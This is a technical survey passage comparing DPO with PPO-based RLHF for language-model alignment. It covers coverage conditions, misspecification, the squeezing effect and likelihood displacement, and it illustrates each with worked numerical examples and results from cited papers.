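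*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique solution if the reference model and the sampling procedure both give every response a positive probability. A fixed dataset does not meet the sampling condition because it leaves out almost all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{1021}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, and some public datasets compare two of them per prompt.

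### Whether DPO can reach policies that PPO cannot

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this freedom. It compares all the policies that PPO could produce using a reward model fitted to a dataset with all the policies that minimise the DPO loss on the same dataset. Theorem 4.1 states that the DPO solutions include every PPO solution and also some policies that PPO could not produce.

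The theorem assumes ideal training, in which the reward model reaches the lowest possible loss, PPO finds the exact optimum for that reward model, and both the reward and the policy can take any form. Under these assumptions, every PPO solution is also a DPO solution. The DPO loss of any policy $\pi$ equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so DPO cannot get below the best reward model's loss. The policy that PPO derives from the best reward model has exactly that loss, so it also minimises the DPO loss.

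For the claim that DPO has additional solutions, Xu and colleagues use a counterexample with three responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. The only pair prefers A to B. If a policy gives A a probability of $a$ and B a probability of $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The DPO loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. DPO may therefore give a probability of 0.1 to A and 0.9 to C, which was never compared with anything. PPO cannot give C any probability, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor and C's reference probability is zero. It gives all the probability to A.

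The counterexample works only because C has a reference probability of exactly zero. A softmax over finite logits never outputs zero, so a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. Once every reference probability is positive, the additional DPO solutions disappear. Take any policy $\pi$ that minimises the DPO loss and use its implicit reward as the reward model. This reward also minimises the reward-model loss, so a developer could have learned it from the data. Its RLHF optimum is

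$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))} = \pi(y \mid x)$$

PPO could therefore have produced the same policy. B's probability of zero corresponds to a reward of minus infinity under both methods. If C had a reference probability of one in a million and the reward model scored it about 1.5 above A, PPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would give C a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.1. A reward model could make an error that large on a response unlike any in its training data.

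With full support, DPO and PPO have the same possible solutions, so any difference must come from which solution training finds. The DPO loss contains no term for C, so C's implicit reward is whatever log-ratio C ends up with after updates on A and B. In RLHF, a separate network scores C, and the KL penalty applies to every response that the policy samples. If C's probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, each sample of C would incur a penalty of 0.92 at $\beta = 0.1$, so C would need a correspondingly higher score to keep rising. In discussing their theorem, Xu and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to the narrow coverage of preference data. They acknowledge that reward models also overrate unfamiliar responses, but say that PPO's KL penalty on generated samples limits the damage.

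Xu and colleagues tested this on a small problem with eight prompts and eight responses. The policy and reward model were small neural networks, and the dataset compared only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised some responses outside the dataset above their reference probability, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of these responses, but PPO gave them low probability and learned the optimal policy. This result supports the explanation based on training more than the theorem, because a policy network of this kind gives every response a positive probability. The test is tiny, but they also report that PPO outperformed DPO on all their larger benchmarks.

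### What each method must assume about coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that the counterexample with A, B and C is too easy. It allows DPO's implicit reward to be wrong by any amount, and it assumes that judges always prefer A to B, which implies an infinite difference in reward. They assume instead that true rewards are finite and that DPO has learned them well, meaning that the average squared error of the implicit reward, over responses sampled from the reference model, is at most some small number $\varepsilon$.

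DPO can still fail. Suppose again that the reference model never produces C, and let the implicit rewards of A and B both be too low by 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, each then has $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to C, the only other response. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite, so the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity, even though it fits A and B almost perfectly.

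The infinity again depends on a reference probability of zero, but the 9.5% could be misplaced without it. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, an error in its implicit reward would have a weight of one millionth in the average, so even a large error would barely change the average. Song and colleagues conclude that the supposed equivalence of DPO and RLHF requires implicit rewards that are accurate for every response, and that supervised learning can guarantee accuracy only on average.

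To rule out such failures, they use a condition called global coverage. It requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy,

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

A policy can put all its probability on any single response, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Under this condition, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Song and colleagues prove that without this condition, neither DPO nor IPO can guarantee any level of performance.

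For the reference model in the apple example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 10. A language model with a cap on response length also satisfies global coverage, but its $C_{\text{glo}}$ is so large that the resulting bound is useless in practice. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 requires a $C_{\text{glo}}$ of about 1.4 billion, and most possible responses are far less likely.

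Online RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is enough because RLHF cannot leave that region if its reward scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. At the optimum for a learned reward $\hat r$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] - \log Z(x) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

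The average of $\hat r/\beta$ is at most $R/\beta$. By Jensen's inequality, $\log Z(x)$ is at least the average of $\hat r/\beta$ under the reference model, which is at least $-R/\beta$. RLHF's shortfall is then proportional to the local constant times the square root of the reward model's error. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

The local constant may still be large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on KL divergence alone can allow exponentially large ratios, so they assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

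The proof of RLHF's advantage in this analysis relies on both sampling and bounded reward scores. Estimating $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ requires samples from the current policy, which offline DPO never draws. If the learned reward of C could grow without limit, RLHF would still fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues consider such growth unrealistic because developers commonly clip or normalise reward scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural bound. Their hybrid algorithm, HyPO, adds the sampled KL term to the DPO loss.

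### When responses share parameters

A network can learn about a response that nobody compared, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of many responses. Suppose that adding detail improves an answer, and that the data contain only comparisons in which a medium answer is chosen over a short one. Suppose also that the policy treats the step from medium to long like the step from short to medium. If the reference model gives short, medium and long answers a third each, and training multiplies the odds of the more detailed answer by $e$ at each step, their probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The medium answer was chosen in the data, but it becomes less likely because probability moves to the long answer, which is better.

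Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. The preference data covered only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online RLHF raised the probability of the best response, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. The features were informative enough for the policies to generalise from the first 50 responses to the others.

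Shared parameters can also lead DPO to the wrong reward. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, as if it were a table with one free entry per response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies policies with too few parameters to do this, which can express only some implicit rewards. If the true reward is among them, DPO with unlimited data finds it and reaches the RLHF optimum. Otherwise DPO is what statisticians call misspecified, and it settles on the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data.

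The example has three possible responses, the best with reward 3, a good one with reward 2 and a poor one with reward 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the probabilities of the best, good and poor responses are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the good response relative to the poor one therefore lowers the probability of the best one. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely.

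Now suppose that nearly all comparisons are between the good and the poor response. Judges prefer the good one 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by increasing $\theta$. The best response loses probability although no judge ranked it below anything. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large $\beta$. The figures below use $\beta = 1$, where the effect is easier to see, and unlimited labels:

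| Training | Good | Best | Poor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs good against poor | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs good against best | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs best against poor | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.75 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
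| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than the reference model in one case and better in the others, although the judges' preferences are the same in every case. RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids this problem because it maximises the average reward of the responses the policy produces. DPO's failure occurs at the exact minimum of the loss with unlimited data, so it doesn't depend on scarce labels or the path of gradient descent.

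The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with a constant of 3. Gopalan and colleagues therefore say that coverage is not sufficient for DPO. This is compatible with the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove, because that guarantee also assumes an accurate implicit reward, which this policy cannot express. The failure also requires uneven data. If developers drew pairs from this reference model, each pair would appear equally often, and DPO would favour the best response.

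It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent every reward function. But it may fit all the comparisons it trains on, because there are far fewer of those. In that case, many policies would still fit the data equally well.

### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose another limit on the equivalence. They claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum gives each human-preferred response a higher probability than its rejected partner. In terms of the reference model, the condition is

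$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

If a preferred response starts out very unlikely, the RLHF optimum can still rank it below the less preferred one. Suppose the reference model gives lemon juice a probability of 90% and salt water 10%, and 60% of judges prefer salt water. At $\beta = 1$, the RLHF optimum raises salt water only to 14%, so the policy still favours lemon juice. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO has a different objective here, because its loss always falls as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens.

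That is true of a single label but not of many labels split 60/40. With those, the DPO loss reaches its minimum of 0.673 when salt water is at 14%, exactly the RLHF optimum, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails. Pushing salt water to 50% would raise the loss to 0.984, because 40% of the labels favour lemon juice.

In the proof that the condition is necessary, widening the gap on one pair lowers the loss, but only because the calculation omits these opposing labels. The calculation also doesn't use the assumption that the condition fails, so it would equally show that the methods differ when the condition holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO is valid whichever response the RLHF optimum favours. The difference between the methods in this example comes from having one label instead of many, since a single label for salt water pushes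 DPO towards 100%.

Their measurements still help show how far reference models' rankings differ from judges' preferences. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, 45.5% of the pairs in a public dataset violated the condition. The difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses had a standard deviation of 46.7 under the reference model, while the reward term that should correct it averaged only 0.20. That average implies a reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that judges prefer the better response 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. Even a correction ten times larger would be small next to the standard deviation of 46.7, much of which may reflect differences in response length.

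Yang and colleagues also deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The share of pairs violating the condition rose to 53%, 57% and 60%. After DPO, these models had length-adjusted win rates of 17%, 15% and 16% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 25% for DPO from the ordinary reference model under an older judge. The experiment included no RLHF run, so it cannot show whether RLHF would have performed better from the same starting point.

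DPO's weighting may also slow the recovery of unlikely chosen responses. If a chosen response's log-probability starts 46.7 below that of its rejected partner and $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Training can therefore almost stop on such a pair while the model still favours the rejected response.

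## How one update moves the probability of other responses

Many policies fit the same preference pairs equally well, so the probability of a response outside the pairs depends on the individual steps of gradient descent. A step on one pair changes parameters that the whole model shares, so it also shifts the probabilities of all other responses. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed these shifts one step at a time. They found that lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability to the most likely response and away from most others. They called this the squeezing effect.

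### Three factors in every update

Suppose an update trains the model on what should follow one text, $s_u$, and the question is how this changes its predictions after another text, $s_o$. Ren and Sutherland write the change in log-probabilities as a product of three factors and the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid s_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(s_o)\; \mathcal{K}(s_o, s_u)\; \mathcal{G}(s_u)$$

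The factor $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's probabilities and the target. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.3, the gap for that token is −0.7, and the gap for every other token is that token's probability. The gap determines the direction and strength of the push on each logit.

The similarity factor $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much an update to the logits after one text also changes the logits after another. It compares the gradients at the two texts and is large when the same parameters affect both in the same way. Ren and Sutherland give the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but barely changes the predictions for dissimilar images.

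The factor $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

A DPO update has two such terms with opposite signs, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. Both are multiplied by $\beta$ times the pair's weight. The formula is accurate only for small steps. To reason about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the similarity of one example to the others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly on the digits. The full calculation takes too much computation for language models, so they tracked a lower bound on the similarity, which was fairly stable.

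### Pushing down a single response

The squeezing effect appears even in a simple model where the network's internal features stay fixed and training changes only the last layer, which turns features into logits. Similarity is then a single number, which combines with the learning rate into one step size, $\eta'$.

The log-probability of a response $y$ is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum over all responses:

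$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1 - p_y$ with respect to $y$'s own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other response $i$. A step that pushes $y$ down therefore lowers its logit by $\eta'(1 - p_y)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta' p_i$. The other logits rise because enlarging their terms in the softmax sum also shrinks $y$'s share of it. They rise in proportion to $p_i$ because the same increase in a logit adds more to the sum when its term is already large.

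The softmax function exponentiates the logits. With $\eta' = 1$, the new probabilities are therefore

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{p_i}}{N} \quad (i \neq y), \qquad p_y' = \frac{p_y\, e^{p_y - 1}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the sum of all the numerators. Every other response gets multiplied by $e^{p_i}$, which is at least one, but it gains only if this factor is larger than $N$.

Suppose a model has four answers to the question about apples. Lemon juice (A) has a probability of 0.70, salt water (B) 0.20, diluted honey (C), which also works, 0.06, and sunlight (D), which doesn't, 0.04. The table shows the result of pushing down different answers with a step of 1:

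| Answer | Start | D pushed down once | D pushed down three times | B pushed down once | A pushed down once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lemon juice | 0.70 | 0.813 | 0.954 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| B, salt water | 0.20 | 0.141 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.281 |
| C, honey | 0.06 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.073 |
| D, sunlight | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.0003 | 0.026 | 0.048 |

One update that pushes down "sunlight" also reduces the probability of "salt water" by 30% and of "honey" by 39%, although nobody judged either answer. "Sunlight" had little probability to lose, and nearly three quarters of the 0.113 that "lemon juice" gains comes from "salt water" and "honey". Pushing down "lemon juice" instead raises the probability of all three other answers.

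A step of 1 is very large, but the pattern doesn't depend on its size. For small steps, the log-probability of a response $i$ other than the target changes by approximately

$$\eta'\,\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares, about 0.535 here, is the chance that two responses sampled from the model are the same. A response gains probability if its own probability plus the target's exceeds this sum. When the target is sunlight, the total is 0.24 for salt water and 0.10 for honey, so both lose probability. When the target is lemon juice, its probability of 0.70 already exceeds 0.535, so every other response gains.

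This formula accounts for the patterns that Ren and Sutherland describe. The most likely response other than the target always gains probability. More responses fall below the threshold when the distribution is more peaked, because the sum of squares is larger, and when the target is less likely, because its probability offsets less of that sum. If all responses are equally likely, the threshold disappears and the freed probability spreads evenly.

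Ren and Sutherland also simulated a classifier with 50 classes, in which a few classes held most of the probability. When they lowered the probability of the most likely class, the probability it lost went to the next most likely classes, and the rest stayed almost unchanged. When they instead lowered the probability of a class that started at about $10^{-5}$, the most likely class gained a lot and all the others fell sharply, including some that had been fairly likely.

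Rare responses do worse than common ones even when both gain probability. Lowering the probability of one response multiplies the ratio of the probabilities of two others, $i$ and $j$, by $e^{\eta'(p_i - p_j)}$, which always favours the likelier one. When lemon juice goes down, salt water gains 41% and honey only 22%. If judges rate salt water and honey equally, the update has suppressed honey relative to salt water as a side effect.

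When training pushes a response up, the gap closes as the model learns it, but when training pushes a response down, the gap is $1 - p_y$, which approaches its maximum as the response becomes rarer. In DPO, only the pair's weight shrinks the push, and that weight depends on how far apart the two responses have moved, not on how rare the rejected one is.

### Pushing one response up and another down

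DPO always pairs a push-down with a push-up. If each of the four answers has its own logit, a DPO step raises the chosen answer's logit by some amount $\delta$ and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount. The model's current probabilities appear in both gaps and cancel when one gap is subtracted from the other. This removes the terms that caused the squeezing, so the logits of the other two answers don't change.

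Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response before the step. The sum by which all the new terms must be divided is

$$N = 1 + p_c\,(e^{\delta} - 1) - p_r\,(1 - e^{-\delta})$$

The chosen response is multiplied by $e^{\delta}/N$. Since $N$ is an average of $e^{\delta}$, 1 and $e^{-\delta}$, weighted by the starting probabilities, it is smaller than $e^{\delta}$, and the chosen response always gains. A response outside the pair changes by a factor of $1/N$, so it loses when $N$ exceeds one. Because $1 - e^{-\delta}$ equals $e^{-\delta}(e^{\delta} - 1)$, this happens exactly when

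$$p_c\, e^{\delta} > p_r$$

With $\delta = 1$, two pairs in which salt water is the chosen answer give these results:

| Answer | Start | Sunlight pushed down alone | Salt water chosen over sunlight | Salt water chosen over lemon juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lemon juice | 0.70 | 0.813 | 0.531 | 0.286 |
| B, salt water | 0.20 | 0.141 | 0.412 | 0.603 |
| C, honey | 0.06 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.067 |
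| D, sunlight | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.044 |

When a judge prefers salt water to sunlight, $0.20 \times e$ is about 0.54, which is above 0.04, so lemon juice and honey both lose 24%. Lemon juice, which gained the most when sunlight went down alone, now loses the most probability. When a judge prefers salt water to lemon juice, 0.54 is less than 0.70, so honey and sunlight each gain 11%. That gain is temporary, because with a single label the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two logits widens, and once the total change in each logit passes 1.25, the answers outside the pair drop below their starting level.

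Unjudged answers can therefore lose probability under a full pair too, but they all change by the same factor. With the first pair, the ratio between the probabilities of honey and lemon juice stays the same, and with the second, so does the ratio between honey and sunlight. If logits are independent, a DPO step does not favour common answers over rare ones among those outside the pair. The push-down calculation alone therefore proves little about DPO. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge in an appendix that the upward push cancels the effect when both responses have the same context, and they leave the interaction to later work.

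### Why the cancellation is incomplete

In a language model, the two responses in a pair share a context only up to the first token where they differ. Suppose the chosen response is "Use lemon juice" and the rejected one is "Use salt water". After "Use", the update pushes "lemon" up and "salt" down, and both pushes act on the same probabilities, as in the calculation for a full pair. At the next token, the update pushes "juice" up after "Use lemon" and "water" down after "Use salt", so the pushes apply in different contexts. They can still partly cancel if the contexts are similar, but they cancel less as the texts diverge.

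Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), addresses the objection that a single step of squeezing cannot explain DPO. Ren notes that Razin and colleagues had also raised this objection. Ren's answer is that the cancellation weakens at later tokens, and squeezing can build up over a long response.

Ren tested this on a small model that predicts each token from the previous one, with 16 possible tokens and fixed random features. The training sequences were tokens drawn uniformly at random. When training only raised the probability of sequences, the predictions became flatter. When it raised one sequence and lowered another of the same length with equal force, the predictions became more peaked, although the most likely token sometimes changed during training. Squeezing can therefore persist even when the two pushes are equal and opposite. But we can infer little about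 its size in practice from this test, because random sequences lack the shared wording of real preference pairs.

The size of this effect also depends on which tokens are unlikely. A long response can be very improbable as a whole even when most of its tokens are quite likely in context. Lowering the probability of the most likely token in a context raises the probability of the alternatives, at least for small steps. Squeezing requires pushing down tokens that the model would rarely have picked at that point. Responses written by other models or by people probably contain more of these tokens, which is why Ren and Sutherland expect off-policy DPO to suffer more.

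### What happened to rephrased answers

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in two families of small open models from 2023 and 2024: Pythia, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each training run used 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH, which contains human preferences about conversations, or UltraFeedback, which contains AI feedback.

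For 500 of the training prompts, they then tracked the log-probabilities of many responses besides the chosen and rejected ones. ChatGPT rewrote each chosen and rejected response twice, once keeping the meaning but changing the words, and once keeping the format but changing the meaning. Other responses included answers to unrelated prompts, random English sentences and scrambled words. None of the rewritten responses appeared in training.

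During off-policy DPO, the average log-probabilities changed as follows:

| Response | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Rose at first, then fell |
| Rephrasings of the chosen response | Fell faster than the chosen response |
| Rejected | Fell faster than its rephrasings |
| Rephrasings of the rejected response | Fell faster than rephrasings of the chosen response |
| Unrelated and scrambled text | Fell |
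| Likeliest token at each position | Rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs |

The rephrasings that keep the meaning are direct evidence about acceptable responses. In one example, the user wants to get rid of the smell of cigarettes in a room. The chosen reply asks what happened, and the rephrasing asks for more details about the odour. Someone who accepts the chosen reply has little reason to reject the rephrasing. No judge compared the rephrasing with another response, so its loss of probability cannot come from a label against it. The objective also gives no reason to lower its probability if it earns about the same reward as a chosen response whose probability should rise. The probability of unrelated sentences and scrambled words fell too, but a good policy should rarely produce those anyway.

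The rephrasings of rejected responses lost probability even faster. This may matter too, because Ren and Sutherland regard the rejected responses in these datasets as less preferred but still reasonable, so many rephrasings of them would also be acceptable.

The evidence is limited because nobody checked whether judges would accept the rephrasings, and the versions that changed the meaning don't count. One or two wordings are also too few to rule out that the same advice became more likely when worded differently.

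The order of the falls in probability is consistent with similarity playing a role. The upward push on the chosen response also pushes its rephrasings up a little, and the downward push on the rejected response also pushes its rephrasings down. But similarity to the pair doesn't explain why nearly everything fell, including text that resembles neither response. Even the chosen response eventually became less likely. This is called likelihood displacement, and it can't happen in the model with four independent logits.

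The last row of the table shows where the probability went. Ren and Sutherland call this quantity the log-probability of the greedy continuation. As Ren explains in the thesis, they follow the chosen response and, at each position, take the most likely next token given the chosen text so far. Despite the name, the resulting string isn't a text that the model would write, and it may not even be grammatical. The measurement shows how concentrated the predictions have become. For a response of 100 tokens, a rise from −113 to −63 would mean that the typical probability of the top token went from 32% to 53%. Ren found a similar rise after sequences of random words, so the predictions also became more concentrated in contexts far from the training data.

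During supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, by contrast, the chosen response kept becoming more likely, while its rephrasings became slightly more likely at first and then slowly less likely. When Ren and Sutherland followed ten epochs of fine-tuning with DPO at the same learning rate, the probabilities of almost all the tracked responses began to fall much faster. They also fell more steeply after ten epochs than after one or none. The theory predicts this, because long fine-tuning makes the model's predictions more peaked and leaves the rejected responses less likely.

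These training runs differ in more than one way, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. A better test is to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts. When Ren and Sutherland did this by including them in the fine-tuning data, the probability of other responses fell more slowly during DPO, and the most likely tokens gained less probability. They also point out that DPO is usually run at a lower learning rate than fine-tuning, which weakens the effect, so their runs with equal learning rates may show a stronger effect than usual.

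### Whether squeezing persists through training

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) argues against explaining whole training runs with a calculation for a single downward push on a response's probability. DPO also pushes preferred responses upward at the same time, and the model changes with every step, so the effect of one update may not have the same direction in later ones.

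To test this, they had the final model answer prompts it had not trained on. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and calculated separately whether the upward and downward parts of the update would make those answers more likely. The calculation multiplies two gradients and adds up the products, so a positive result means that part of the update moves the model towards its eventual answers. The results closely matched the actual effect of single updates.

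When training only pushed responses down, in a task where the model has to forget certain facts, the updates moved Llama 3.2 models steadily towards their final answers. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's claim that pushing some responses down steers a model towards particular others. With DPO, by contrast, the upward pushes accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers in Pythia-2.8B on prompts similar to the training data, and the downward pushes had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the downward pushes steered the model away from its final answers at first and towards them later in training, while the upward pushes did the reverse. In Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model, the downward pushes also steered towards the final answers only in the later phase.

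This weakens the idea that pushing responses down raises the probability of the same favoured response throughout training. It doesn't refute the squeezing effect, though, because Wang and colleagues followed only the answer that the final model reaches by always taking the most likely token. Squeezing moves probability towards whatever is most likely at the time, which early in training may be something else. They followed only one answer per prompt, so their results also don't show whether rare acceptable answers lost probability along the way.

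They also found that removing the downward pushes early in training lowered the final model's win rate, even though at that stage the pushes pointed away from the model's eventual answers on the second dataset. A developer who removed all downward pushes to protect rare responses would probably get lower-quality responses overall.

Evidence for more peaked predictions comes from a much larger model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes both images and text as input, to write captions. The rejected captions were slightly altered versions of good ones, written by GPT-4o. They compared standard DPO with a version that weakens the push on a rejected caption when the model already finds it unlikely, an idea related to gradient gating. Both runs used 10,000 simple examples and started from the same model, and 1,000 further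 examples served to measure the changes:

| Measure | Standard DPO | Weaker push on unlikely captions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token in sample cases | Often above 80% | About 50–60% |
| Total variation distance from the starting model | About 0.45 | About 0.15 |
| Calibration error after training | About 0.25 | 0.08–0.10 |

Total variation distance is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, and calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Standard DPO moved about three times as much probability and roughly doubled the calibration error, from 0.12 to 0.25.

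Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO's weighting doesn't prevent this. The weight vanishes for pairs that the model separates very widely, but many rejected responses are already unlikely while the weight is still between 0.01 and 0.2, so its effect can still add up over many updates.

The comparison fits the squeezing effect, but it also has a simpler explanation. Weakening some of the push-downs makes training weaker overall, which keeps the model closer to its starting point whether or not those push-downs were the harmful ones. A fairer control would weaken all the push-downs equally, by the same average amount. Zhang and colleagues trained a version with a constant weight, and its captions scored 141.5 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, against 142.6 for the full method. Most of the quality therefore didn't depend on singling out the unlikely captions. A high probability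 for the top token is also not a fault in itself, since for many images only one next word fits. Testing whether good captions disappeared would require tracking the probabilities of particular acceptable alternatives, as Ren and Sutherland did with their rephrasings.

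## Why the preferred response can lose probability too

If every response has its own logit, a DPO step always makes the chosen response more probable. In real language models, training often makes it less probable. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, during repeated training on 100 pairs of human preferences:

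| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The widening gap lowers the DPO loss, even though the log-probability of the chosen responses falls by 61. A thousand passes over the same pairs is far more than usual, but chosen responses also lose probability in ordinary training. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, the implicit reward of the chosen responses under DPO rises briefly and then declines.

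### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It has occurred if the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses are both lower after training than before. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses a similar term, "probability displacement", for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero.

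Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, it is benign if "Use lemon juice" loses probability to "Lemon juice works well", but catastrophic if that probability goes to the advice to leave the slices in the sun.

These labels don't show whether training has suppressed a good answer. A chosen response can lose probability because a better one gained it, which is what the objective is designed to produce. Displacement can also be labelled benign even when a rare good answer disappears, because the label depends only on which responses gain probability. For example, if a new wording of the lemon juice advice takes probability from both the old wording and the salt-water answer, the displacement still counts as benign.

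### How shared parameters pull the chosen response down

A language model computes each token's logit from two lists of numbers. The first is the hidden embedding $h$, which the model computes from the text so far. The second is the token's unembedding $W_v$, which the model has for every token $v$. The logit is their inner product, $z_v = W_v \cdot h$, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

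When each response is a single token, with $c$ chosen over $r$, a DPO step adds a multiple of $h$ to $W_c$ and subtracts the same multiple from $W_r$. These changes affect only the logits of $c$ and $r$, as in the calculation with independent logits. But the step also adds a multiple of $W_c - W_r$ to $h$, and every logit depends on $h$. The logit of each token $v$ therefore also changes in proportion to $W_v \cdot (W_c - W_r)$.

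Razin and colleagues add up these effects. Writing $\pi_v$ for the current probability of token $v$, the log-probability of the chosen token changes at a rate proportional to

$$m \;-\; (1 - \pi_c + \pi_r)\, W_c \cdot W_r \;-\; \sum_{v \neq c,r} \pi_v\, W_v \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

The term $m$ combines the squared lengths of $h$, $W_c$ and $W_r$. It is never negative, and it raises the chosen token's probability. The middle term lowers that probability when the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens point in similar directions, because moving $h$ away from the rejected token then also moves it away from the chosen one. The sum covers all other tokens. Those whose unembeddings align with $W_c - W_r$ gain probability, which lowers the chosen token's probability more if they are already likely.

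If $h$ stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the chosen token cannot lose probability. Razin and colleagues therefore object that squeezing alone cannot explain displacement.

A small example shows the opposite case, in which only $h$ changes. A model has to say whether it agrees with a statement, and the training pair prefers "No" to "Never". Let the unembeddings be (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never", (1, 0) for "Yes" and (−1, 0.5) for "Nope", and let $h$ start at (2, 6). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), so training raises the first entry of $h$:

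| Token | $h = (2, 6)$ | $h = (3, 6)$ | $h = (4, 6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 76% | 48% | 12% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Yes | 10% | 48% | 87% |
| Nope | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
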